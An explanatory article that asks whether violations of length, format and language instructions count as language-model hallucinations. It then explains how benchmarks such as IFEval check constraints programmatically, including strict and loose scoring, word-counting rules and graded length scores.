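# Checking length, format and language constraints in generated text, and the hallucinations such checks miss

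## Is a broken instruction a hallucination?

Large language models sometimes write text that is false, or unsupported by the material they were given, but reads as fluently as the rest. This is usually called hallucination. Some researchers now also use the word for answers that are too long or in the wrong format or language. This grouping matters in practice because a few lines of code can detect an answer that is too long, while detecting a false statement usually takes a reader who knows the facts.

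Both failures occur in conditional text generation, where the output has to match something the user supplied. Suppose a user pastes in a news article and asks a model to summarise it in French, in at most 100 words, as JSON (a structured data format that programs can read). The *request* is the part of the prompt that specifies the task, here summarising. The word limit, the JSON format and the French are *constraints*, explicit conditions on the output. The article is the *source text*, which the summary must be faithful to, and the *output* is what the model returns.

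For each of these constraints, a programmer can write a *checker* (many papers say *verifier*), a deterministic program that takes the output and the constraint and returns pass or fail. One checker counts words, another runs a JSON parser, and a third uses *language identification*, which automatically classifies the language of a text. Checkers sometimes reject an output that keeps the constraint (a *false fail*) or accept one that breaks it (a *false pass*). *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of constraints that the checkers pass, or the share of prompts for which they pass every constraint. Developers also train models on these verdicts, which is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

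None of the three checkers compares the summary with the article, so a summary can pass them all and still report the opposite of what happened. Detecting that error requires a person or a second model, such as an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. False or unsupported content in an output that passes every check is an *on-constraint hallucination*. *Response quality*, meaning how well the output answers the request, is separate from both accuracy and constraint compliance, since a summary can be useless even if it is accurate and short enough.

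In the opposite case, the model returns valid JSON in good French and every sentence agrees with the article, but the summary runs to 140 words. Published definitions differ on whether that is a hallucination.

### How the meaning widened

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the technical use of "hallucination" to machine translation. In 2019 Katherine Lee and colleagues applied it to translations unrelated to the source sentence, which small changes to that sentence could trigger. For summarisation, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span, a run of consecutive words, that the input document does not support. Paraphrases do not count, nor does anything a reader could infer from the document, and the quality of the summary does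 not affect the judgement. Maynez and colleagues contrast summarisation with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where the model has to make things up.

Maynez and colleagues use the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because it misuses a name from the article. Another summary gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an extrinsic hallucination because that name appears nowhere in the article. A third added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but also counts as extrinsic because the article did not mention the year.

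Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, drawn from 500 BBC articles with four machine summaries and one human summary each. They report hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were false. The researchers were still willing to accept true additions that improved a summary.

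Under this definition, the 140-word summary contains no hallucination. Its excess length is a property of the whole text, so an annotator would have no span to mark.

The meaning of "hallucination" shifted as models began to answer questions without a source text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Ziwei Ji and colleagues still defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, and they discussed true additions as a kind of hallucination that might improve a summary. But Liu and colleagues note that this survey and many later works stretched "source" to include general knowledge of the world, so that a false answer about a Nobel prize counted as a hallucination, as a distorted summary did.

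*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how definitions of hallucination moved from unfaithfulness to a source, to falsehood about the world, and then to conflict with instructions, context or logic. The paper finds that researchers also disagree about how plausible the error must be. Some require only that it be fluent, while the strictest require that the model state it with unwarranted confidence.

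Official guidance also uses the broad meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, defines the term primarily as false content, confidently presented, but also includes outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input". Read literally, this definition covers the 140-word summary.

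### Where the taxonomies put instructions

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the classification of hallucinations that most directly covers instructions. It divides hallucinations into failures of *factuality*, which is agreement with facts about the world, and failures of *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the user's input. Factuality failures include contradictions of known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as a "Parisian tiger" driven extinct by the Eiffel Tower.

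Faithfulness hallucinations have three subtypes. In *context inconsistency*, the output disagrees with supplied material, as when a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the summary moves it to a mountain range. In *logical inconsistency*, the output contradicts itself, as when a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. In *instruction inconsistency*, the output departs from what the user told the model to do. For example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. The reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination because the user wanted a translation.

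Huang and colleagues count only unintentional departures from non-malicious instructions as instruction inconsistency, because some departures serve safety guidelines. A checker cannot make this distinction. If a model declines to summarise an article on safety grounds and returns a sentence of apology, the JSON checker still reports a failure. A failed check is therefore good evidence of an instruction inconsistency, but not proof.

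Answering a question instead of translating it is a different kind of error from writing 140 words instead of 100, and *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Two of the 11 types in its taxonomy concern instructions. *Task type inconsistency* means that the model did a different task, such as removing the duplicates from a list of numbers when told to add them up. *Task requirement inconsistency* means that the model did the right task but missed a requirement, such as format, length, subject or tone. In the running example, a French translation of the whole article would be a task type inconsistency, while a summary in English, or in plain prose, or in 140 words, would be a task requirement inconsistency.

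Xu and colleagues' dataset also includes outputs that fail a requirement only if they otherwise agree with the input and with general knowledge. An accurate but overlong summary is therefore a clear example of this error. Xu and colleagues connect the error to the failures measured by IFEval, a 2023 benchmark built on instructions that a program can check.

A short program can detect some errors in this category, such as the wrong format or length, but mostly not errors of subject or tone. A simple checker would miss the example Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate the category. The prompt asks for a "high level semantic category" for a sentence about surging stock markets, and the faulty output is "Market Trends/Stock Market Performance". Deciding that this is not high-level enough takes judgement.

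In their test set, 40 of the 1,124 hallucinated samples are task type failures and 102 are requirement failures, about 13% between them. That share says nothing about ordinary use. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct outputs, then sampled by task and by type of error. (Their trained detector recognised requirement failures less reliably than most other types.)

### The case for counting it

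The argument for calling a broken instruction a hallucination is that instructions are part of the user's input, just as an article to be summarized is. An output that departs from either is therefore unfaithful to what the user supplied. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize this by defining I(q) as the set of explicit and implicit instructions in a query q. A response is a faithfulness hallucination if it fails to satisfy at least one instruction in I(q), and they note that every statement in such a response may be correct. Asked when Joe Biden took office and whom he had defeated, a model that gives only the correct date has hallucinated, though to a lesser degree than one that answers neither part. By the same definition, a 101-word summary is a hallucination if the user set a limit of 100 words.

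Two 2026 papers use the term this way. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) lists "instruction hallucination" beside factual and faithfulness hallucination, and gives wrong format and ignored length limits as examples. *HalluClear* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the same category for an agent that disregards a step such as "Click on the back button on the screen." Its justification is that an agent sees only part of its environment, so it has no grounds for treating the user's instruction as redundant. If the instruction looks poor, the agent should at least examine it in its reasoning. Specialist agents often proceeded as though the instruction did not exist, which resembles having a false picture of the situation.

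A more formal argument comes from Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, who models hallucinations as violations of binary constraint functions. Each function Hₖ(x, y) takes an input x and an output y and returns 1 if y violates the k-th constraint, and 0 otherwise. For the running example one could write:

- H₁ = 1 if the summary has more than 100 words
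- H₂ = 1 if it is not valid JSON
- H₃ = 1 if it is not in French
- H₄ = 1 if any statement in it conflicts with the article

An overall indicator H equals 1 if any of the four does. Because some violations are worse than others, Mohandas also defines a cost, the sum of wₖHₖ, in which each weight wₖ reflects how serious the violation is. This notation represents a broken word limit and a false statement in the same way, so the same statistics can bound how often either occurs.

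They do share notation. A programmer can write H₁ in one line, but H₄ needs something that understands the article, and calling H₄ a function does not provide that. Mohandas's wording is inconsistent on this point. H = 1 first marks "a hallucination or other constraint violation", but a page later Mohandas treats the probability that H = 1 as the hallucination probability.

Li and colleagues' formula has a different weakness in that it is too broad. It rests on a basic definition under which any response outside the set of acceptable ones is a hallucination, so every error qualifies. They concede that, taken literally, even a correct answer in unexpected wording would qualify. Their definition in words is narrower. It covers plausible responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected", which hardly describes an accurate summary of 101 words.

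### The case against

Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for output that describes the world incorrectly. They ask anyone who uses the word to specify three things in advance. The *reference world* W specifies what is true for the task, and it includes the history of the interaction, including any instructions. The *view function* V selects the part of W that is relevant to the input and visible to the model. The *conflict policy* P determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Together, these choices define a truth function T, which labels any claim c as true, false or unknown.

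The evaluator then breaks the output y into C(y), the set of atomic claims that y expresses and the user can observe. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Their summarisation example shows the steps. An article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply chains. The summary gives the revenue correctly, but adds that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The article is the reference world and, under the policy, nothing overrides it. The revenue claim is therefore true and the other two are false, so the summary contains hallucinations.

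In the running example, a 60-word French summary of that article with the same two errors, written as valid JSON, passes all three checkers but is a hallucination. A 140-word summary that reports the shortfall correctly fails the length checker, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because every claim in it is true.

The answer changes if the output describes itself. Suppose it opens with "here is your 100-word summary", or the JSON includes a field that gives the word count as 98. The output now makes a claim about its length that anyone can show to be false by counting the words. Similarly, *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, defines "outcome hallucination" in its error rubric as a false claim to have completed the task despite evidence to the contrary, so a failure counts only if the agent also reports success.

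Liu and colleagues say little about instructions, but they distinguish hallucinations from instruction-following errors, which they describe as "Correct beliefs, goal ignored." In their example, a user tells a browser agent to click "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that announces it will click Submit is hallucinating, since there is no such button. In a later discussion of what is not hallucination, they write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination" and exclude planning errors, where the model understands the world correctly but chooses a poor action, and incentive errors, where training or prompting leads it to answer confidently despite uncertainty. That discussion does not mention format or length, but their description of instruction-following errors suggests that a model that exceeds a word limit it has correctly understood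 is not hallucinating.

A defender of the broad usage could answer that submitting a text in reply to "at most 100 words" implies that it has at most 100 words, much as trying to click a button implies that the button exists. Liu and colleagues leave some room for this argument, since they sometimes speak of claims that an output implies and leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the evaluation, although their formal definition refers to claims the output expresses. But if every output implies that it follows its instructions, then every instruction failure involves a false claim, and the category of correct beliefs with the goal ignored is empty, which Liu and colleagues evidently don't intend.

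Other critics of the broad usage define hallucination differently. In *HalluLens* (2025), Yejin Bang and colleagues object that the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues conflates hallucination with factuality, and they return to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Kim and colleagues would limit the word to confident incorrectness, which excludes answers that express uncertainty. But they allow that an answer may be incorrect relative to a source, the facts or an instruction, so their definition does not by itself exclude the overlong summary.

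Both camps can agree on everything that happened in the 140-word case and still disagree about whether to call it a hallucination. The broad usage is reasonable if hallucination includes being unfaithful to the user's instructions. The narrow usage is better for measurement, because a word counter can detect a broken length limit but not made-up content.

### What a hallucination rate counts

A published hallucination rate depends on which outputs its definition of hallucination includes. Four versions of the TechCorp summary, all in French and in valid JSON, show how much the counts can differ by definition.

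| Output | Constraint checks | Maynez and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words, says TechCorp beat expectations | pass | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| 140 words, accurate | fail | none | hallucination | none |
| 140 words, accurate, but gives its own length as 98 words | fail | hallucination, if the length statement is part of the summary | hallucination | hallucination |
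| 60 words, adds a true fact that is not in the article | pass | hallucination | hallucination | depends on the reference world |

The last entry is open because the article neither supports nor contradicts the added fact. An unknown claim is a hallucination only if the evaluator has also decided to treat whatever the article omits as false.

Readers of published hallucination rates often cannot tell which kind of error was counted. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most measured a single error rate. The audit was mainly about uncertainty rather than instructions, but a single rate separates neither confident errors from other errors nor broken instructions from hallucinations.

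A benchmark's score may not measure everything its definition of hallucination covers. Cherif includes ignored length limits in the taxonomy, but the benchmark's composite score combines factual accuracy, semantic coherence and fabrication rate, none of which measures length or format.

Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The running example, with invented figures, illustrates one possible meaning. Suppose 15 of 100 summaries contradict the article and 14 exceed the word limit, with 4 doing both. If either failure counts as a hallucination, 25 summaries are hallucinated. A developer then adds a step that counts the words and has the model shorten any summary over the limit. If the step always works and leaves the factual errors unchanged, the hallucination rate falls from 25% to 15%, a 40% reduction, but the same 15 summaries still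 contradict the article.

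## How does a program decide whether an instruction was followed?

The word counter in that example works like the checkers that researchers have used since 2023. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) established this approach with the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted to measure how well models follow instructions without relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive and whose judgements are hard to reproduce, or on a second model, which may judge wrongly. So they tested only *verifiable instructions*, which are constraints that a program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words".

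IFEval has 25 types of verifiable instruction, in nine groups.

| Group | What the instructions ask for |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include certain words; use a word N times; avoid certain words; use a letter N times |
| Language | write the entire response in a given language |
| Length | a number of words; of sentences; of paragraphs; of paragraphs, one of which starts with a given word |
| Detectable content | a postscript; at least N placeholders in square brackets |
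| Detectable format | exactly N bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one of several listed answers; at least N highlighted sections; N marked sections; JSON |
| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two responses separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | all capitals; all lowercase; a certain frequency of fully capitalised words |
| Start and end | finish with an exact phrase; wrap the response in double quotation marks |
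| Punctuation | no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they considered them either easy to verify or common in real applications. Some were clearly chosen because they are easy to verify, such as the ban on commas. Hardly anyone needs an email without commas, though many users want a word limit. The researchers planned to bring later prompts closer to real use.

### Building the prompts

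The benchmark contains 541 prompts with 834 instructions, or about 1.5 per prompt. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with producing such prompts by simply adding several instructions to the end of a request like "write an essay". The instructions may conflict, for example by requiring both five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. And if an instruction always has the same wording, a good score may only show that the model handles that wording.

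They therefore worked in four steps:

1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly selected instructions to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task, to identify illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase the remaining prompts.
4. They checked and edited the results by hand, one at a time.

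The benchmark's code also includes a table of conflicting instruction types, in Google Research's *instructions_registry.py*. In this table, JSON conflicts with every other type except required keywords and forbidden words. That would rule out the running example, a French summary in JSON of at most 100 words, although a user could reasonably ask for one and a model could write it. JSON is probably listed this way because each checker processes the whole output, so a word counter would count the JSON field names along with the summary.

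### From identifier to verdict

The people who built the IFEval dataset interpreted each prompt in advance and stored it with a list of identifiers and arguments, so the checker does not have to interpret it. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations hosted by the UK government, gives an example on its *IFEval* page. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have no commas, at least three highlighted sections and at least 300 words. The prompt's identifiers are `punctuation:no_comma`, `detectable_format:number_highlighted_sections` and `length_constraints:number_words`.

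The part before the colon gives the group, and the part after it gives the type. A registry maps each identifier to a checker, and the arguments fill in the details, here the number 300 and the relation "at least". In simplified form, two of the checkers and the function that selects between them look like this:

```
no_comma(output):
    return "," does not occur in output

number_words(output, num_words, relation):
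    n = count_words(output)
    if relation is "at least":  return n >= num_words
    if relation is "less than": return n < num_words

is_followed(output, identifier, arguments):
    if output is blank: return False
    checker = registry[identifier]
    return checker(output, arguments)
```

The test for blank output comes from the scoring code that Google Research published. Without it, a model could satisfy "no commas" and any upper word limit by returning nothing. (What `count_words` should treat as a word is less obvious than it looks, and the next section deals with it.)

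None of these functions checks whether the text is about Raymond III, so a 300-word biography of somebody else would pass if it had three highlighted sections and no commas. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, acknowledge that neither IFEval nor the benchmark they derived from it explicitly assesses the task in the prompt. They consider this acceptable because satisfying the constraints is a necessary part of following the whole prompt. That is a fair defence of IFEval as a test of constraints, but a response can satisfy every constraint without following the whole prompt.

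The method also depends on identifiers and arguments that match the wording of the prompt. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AM-Thinking-v1*, use IFEval's checkers to train a reasoning model and print a sample of the checker's input. The prompt asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, with "at least 3 bullet points" and fewer than 100 words. The first constraint is stored as `number_bullet_lists` with the value 3, but IFEval defines that type as an exact number of bullets. If the checker follows that definition, it will fail an answer with four bullets even though the answer meets the prompt's bullet requirement.

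### Strict and loose scoring

*Strict* scoring applies the checker to the model's exact output. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this wrongly fails some outputs. In their example, the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*". The asterisks put the sentence in bold in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A reader would say the model had complied, but a program that searches for the exact phrase does not find it.

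*Loose* scoring is their remedy. It runs the same checker on several edited versions of the output and passes the instruction if any version passes:

loose(y, c) = max { strict(e₁(y), c), …, strict(e₈(y), c) }

Here y is the output, c is the constraint, strict gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and e₁ to e₈ are eight ways of editing the output. The eight edits come from three basic transformations:

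- remove Markdown font markers, such as asterisks
- remove the first line, in case it is an introduction like "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, in case it is a closing remark like "Hope it helps."

Each of the three can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. One combination leaves the output unchanged, so a loose score is never lower than the strict score for the same outputs. In the cake example, the version without asterisks contains the exact phrase, so the output correctly passes.

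The same procedure can also create false passes, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A response that exceeds a word limit may fall below it once the program deletes the first line, even if that line was part of the answer rather than an introduction. The error can be large because a line in Google Research's code runs to the next line break, so it may be a whole paragraph. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes three paragraphs of 90 words each, deleting the first and last lines leaves one 90-word paragraph, and the 270-word response passes.

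Loose scoring can also pass a combination of instructions that no single version of the output satisfies, because the code tests each instruction separately. Suppose the cake email has a limit of 100 words and the model writes 104, with the postscript on the last line. The unedited email passes the test for the closing phrase, and the version without its last line passes the word limit. Loose scoring therefore counts both instructions as followed, even though the full email is too long and the shortened one lacks the closing phrase.

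A comment in the code describes the loose test as "an upper bound for following instructions", and Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complement to the strict criterion. Strict scoring is safer for length limits and forbidden words, where deleting text can only help the model. Loose scoring makes more sense for exact phrases, where formatting is a common cause of compliant responses being marked as failures.

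### Two ways of counting

In IFEval, *instruction-level accuracy* is the share of constraints that pass, and *prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts whose constraints all pass.

If a model receives 10 prompts with two constraints each and breaks one constraint in each of three prompts, it has kept 17 of the 20 constraints, so its instruction-level accuracy is 85%. It has kept both constraints in seven of the 10 prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 70%. If two of the three violations had occurred in the same prompt, instruction-level accuracy would still be 85%, but prompt-level accuracy would be 80%.

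Combining the two ways of counting with strict and loose scoring gives four scores for each model. Zhou and colleagues reported all four for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's PaLM 2:

| Metric, 2023 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

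Converted from percentages to counts, the strict scores show that GPT-4 broke 137 of the 834 instructions, across 125 of the 541 prompts. Most of its failed prompts therefore had just one broken instruction. Under loose scoring, 13 of GPT-4's failed prompts and 21 of PaLM 2 S's passed. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of these passes were correct, like the cake email, and how many were false.

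Prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy can also change by different amounts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares ways of training a model to predict several tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Its proposed method scored 2.22 percentage points higher than ordinary one-token training on prompt-level strict accuracy, but only 0.96 points higher at the instruction level. On the full set, that is 12 more prompts without a violation and eight more instructions followed, so the remaining violations were concentrated in fewer prompts.

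Prompt-level accuracy is closer to what most users care about, since a summary that is short enough but not valid JSON will still break the software that reads it. Ji and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing rule in training, where a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes every instruction under strict scoring and 0 otherwise. Instruction-level accuracy is more useful for finding which constraints a model has trouble with. Inspect Evals also reports a "final accuracy", the average of all four scores, which does not correspond to any one definition of following instructions. For GPT-4 in 2023, it would be 81.3%.

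### Scores since 2023

Zhou and colleagues caution that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S are not directly comparable because they differ greatly in size. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on prompt-level strict accuracy in 2023. Two years later, Dong and colleagues tested 46 models on the same measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 95.9%. The best model with downloadable weights, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, reached 92.1%, and the smallest Qwen3 model scored 58.0%. Dong and colleagues had first corrected test cases they found flawed or ambiguous, so their test was not exactly the same as the 2023 one.

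Developers have since reported slightly higher scores. LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard, which tracks 151 models, lists 96.5% for Sarvam-105B-1711, the model behind Indian company Sarvam AI's flagship chat service. That November 2026 figure is prompt-level strict accuracy averaged over four samples. Liquid AI reported 96.66% the same month for LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is listed at 92.4%.

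These scores leave little room for improvement. Models at 96.5% and 95.9% fail only about 19 and 22 of the 541 prompts, respectively. Small models now score about as high as the large ones of 2023. *IronLLM* (2026) reports 75.6 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, close to GPT-4's original prompt-level strict score. Researchers have responded with harder tests, including IFBench, which has 58 constraint types, and IFEval++, which varies the wording and details of IFEval's prompts.

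Small differences between published scores mean little unless the developers used the same metric. The leaderboard entries for LFM3-1.7B and K-EXAONE 2.0 do not specify a metric, and neither does *IronLLM*. Two other leaderboard entries are marked as loose. GPT-4's score in 2023 varied by more than eight points depending on which of the four metrics was used.

The result also depends on which text the checkers receive. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes an evaluation setup that runs the checkers on the reasoning as well as the final answer, so a comma in the reasoning fails a "no commas" instruction even if the answer contains none. The paper instead reports scores with the reasoning removed, for its own model (78.2) and an earlier one, EvoLM (77.6). These scores are comparable with each other,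 but not with the score published by EvoLM's developers, who ran the checkers on the reasoning too.

### Constraints that resist the method

Zhou and colleagues say their method cannot handle instructions such as "write with a funny tone" or a request for detailed reasoning "but do not overexplain". The standard is unclear in both cases because readers disagree about what is funny and how much explanation is too much. A checker needs a rule, fixed in advance, that it can apply to the characters, words or structure of any output.

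Readers may agree on whether an instruction was followed even when a program can't check it. For example, they may all agree on whether a summary mentions the reason for a company's poor results, but a model can express that reason in many ways. A list of keywords would miss some of them and match irrelevant sentences, so the program would have to understand the text.

One sample prompt in Zhou and colleagues' paper combines an instruction that a program can check with one that it can't. It asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone 5 minutes and 28 seconds ahead of UTC, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeats the request and proposes "Timey-Wimey 5:28". Repeating the request is one of IFEval's 25 instruction types, and a program can check it by comparing the start of the output with the stored text. No checker evaluates whether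 the name is funny or memorable, so a response with a dull name would also pass.

For instructions that code cannot verify, researchers usually turn to an LLM judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval and IFBench for constraints that code can verify and FollowBench for those it cannot. FollowBench also includes constraints on content, situation and style, and GPT-4o-mini grades the answers. This extends the test to tone and subject matter, but the scores then depend on another model's judgement, which Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to avoid.

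## How is length checked, and what counts as a word?

An instruction like "at most 100 words" does not fully specify what a program should count. Whoever writes the checker must choose a unit, such as words, characters, sentences, paragraphs or tokens, and decide which part of the output to count, since it may include headings, markup or an opening remark. They must also decide how the count should compare with the target, such as exactly, at most, at least or around. Two checkers that differ in any of these choices can produce opposite results for the same text.

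### Counting words

The sentence "The state-of-the-art model doesn't cost €1,200." can pass or fail an eight-word limit, depending on how a program counts words. If the program splits the text at spaces, the sentence has six words and passes. Treating each run of letters or digits as a word gives 11 words, so the sentence fails, because this method splits "state-of-the-art" into four words, "doesn't" into "doesn" and "t", and "1,200" into "1" and "200".

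IFEval's code uses the second rule. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py*, the test file for the benchmark's counting functions, requires a count of six for "Hyphenated-word has two word counts.", while splitting at spaces would give five. The word-counting function matches the pattern `\w+`, a run of letters, digits or underscores, so it also splits words at apostrophes and numbers at commas.

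Other researchers count words differently. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits text at spaces. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares the cost of processing different languages, uses Unicode's standard word segmentation, so it splits at hyphens but keeps "doesn't" and "1,200" whole. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for length instructions, counts each run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, keeps hyphenated words and contractions whole and ignores numerals.

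| Rule | state-of-the-art | doesn't | €1,200 | Whole sentence | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with any hyphens and apostrophes, no numerals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | pass |
| Split at spaces | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | pass |
| Unicode segmentation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | fail |
| Runs of letters, digits and apostrophes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | fail |
| Runs of letters or digits | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 | fail |

Most English sentences contain fewer awkward cases, so the choice of rule mainly affects whether outputs close to the limit pass. French has more because it often joins short words with apostrophes. "L'entreprise n'a pas atteint l'objectif" (the company did not reach its target) has five words if a program splits at spaces, but eight under IFEval's rule. A French summary that a user counts as 90 words could therefore fail a 100-word limit.

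### Characters, sentences and tokens

Splitting at spaces does not work for Chinese or Japanese, which are normally written without them. According to the documentation of textmetrics, a text-counting library, such text "stays one word", so a Chinese essay of 3,000 characters would satisfy any upper word limit. IFEval's pattern does little better, since it starts a new word only after a space or punctuation mark.

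Benchmarks therefore usually count characters in these languages. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, splits text at spaces for languages written in the Latin alphabet and counts characters for East Asian ones. LIFEBench adds the number of Chinese characters to the number of English words, which gives a sensible count for a Chinese sentence containing an English product name. Its rule would not work for Japanese, because the Unicode range it uses for Chinese characters leaves out kana, the Japanese syllabic signs. "私は本を読む" (I read books) has six characters, but only three fall within the range.

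Length checks also need a rule for whether punctuation counts. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) tested small Qwen models on 329 Chinese prompts, using a program outside the model to count characters during generation and check the result. At first both the program and the checker counted punctuation. Yuan then corrected the checker to ignore punctuation, among other changes, and rescored the same answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the number of answers that met every constraint fell from 248 to 233. Once the program also ignored punctuation, 259 answers in a new run met every constraint.

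Even in English, "characters" is ambiguous. The example sentence has 47 characters with spaces and 42 without. An accented letter may be stored as one code point or as a letter plus a separate accent, so textmetrics counts what a reader would see as one character.

To count sentences, a program has to identify which full stops end one. Google Research's test file includes the sentence "The U.S.A has many Ph.D. students." followed by a second sentence that contains ".com". The correct count is two, but a program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space would find three. Willy, Bird and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.tokenize.punkt*, describe Punkt, a common alternative that builds a model of abbreviations, word combinations and words that start sentences. It can still fail on an unfamiliar abbreviation, or where a full stop both marks an abbreviation and ends the sentence,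 as in "She works for Acme Inc. Next year she retires." Headings and bullet points often have no full stop, so a splitter may join them to the next sentence. Paragraphs are easier to count if the prompt specifies the separator, such as a blank line.

Tokens are convenient for developers, who set output limits in them. But different models split the same text into different tokens, and a reader cannot count tokens by eye.

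### Which text counts, and how close is close enough?

Zhan and colleagues count everything visible in the output, including headings and Markdown, so a five-item list gains five words if each item starts with a hyphen and a space. IFEval's rule doesn't count those hyphens. If the output is JSON, a checker can avoid counting field names by parsing it and measuring only the field that contains the summary.

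Yuan excludes more. A user who asks for 500 characters wants 500 characters of content, so Yuan also measured an "effective body", without remarks addressed to the user or exact duplicate sentences. Of 72 answers that the models had the chance to rewrite after failing a check, 62 met the required length by the ordinary count but only 55 by this one. (Padding a text to reach a minimum length is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

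The comparison relation can cause off-by-one errors. IFEval's "less than 100" excludes 100, so if a dataset builder stores "at most 100 words" in that form, the checker wrongly fails every answer of exactly 100 words.

Checking a request for "around 100 words" requires a tolerance. If N is the target, n the count and t the tolerance, an output passes when |n − N| ≤ t × N. With a 10% tolerance, a target of 100 words allows 90 to 110, but a target of eight allows only eight, because 10% of eight is less than one word. Users usually don't specify a tolerance, so the pass rate partly depends on how whoever wrote the checker interpreted "around".

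Asking for a small range of lengths instead of an exact count can raise compliance a great deal. Zhan and colleagues asked models for short answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and separately for answers of 8 to 12 words. Across the six models with usable results in both tests, average compliance was about 47% for exact counts and 89% for the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 58% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on exact counts, at 82%. The wording of the instruction also affects these rates. Most misses were small, and a typical one was the six-word answer "The capital of France is Paris." in reply to a request for five words.

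### Graded scores

With a 100-word limit, a pass/fail check treats 101 words and 3,000 words as the same failure. This suits a form field that rejects long entries, but it hides most of the difference between a model that slightly exceeds the limit and one that far exceeds it. A *graded* measure lowers the score as the error grows.

MaXIFE applies a quadratic penalty to excess length. If R is the excess as a fraction of the limit, the score is max(0, 1 − 20R²). With a limit of 100 words, a 120-word response has R = 0.2 and scores 0.2. Any response over 122 words scores zero.

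LIFEBench first calculates the *Length Deviation*:

LD = (output length − target length) / target length

It then converts each deviation into a *Length Score* between 0 and 100. For an exact target, the formula is:

- LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the output is too short
- LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is long enough or too long

Any output that meets an "at most" or "at least" constraint scores 100. Otherwise, the second line applies to outputs over an "at most" limit, and the first line applies to outputs under an "at least" minimum.

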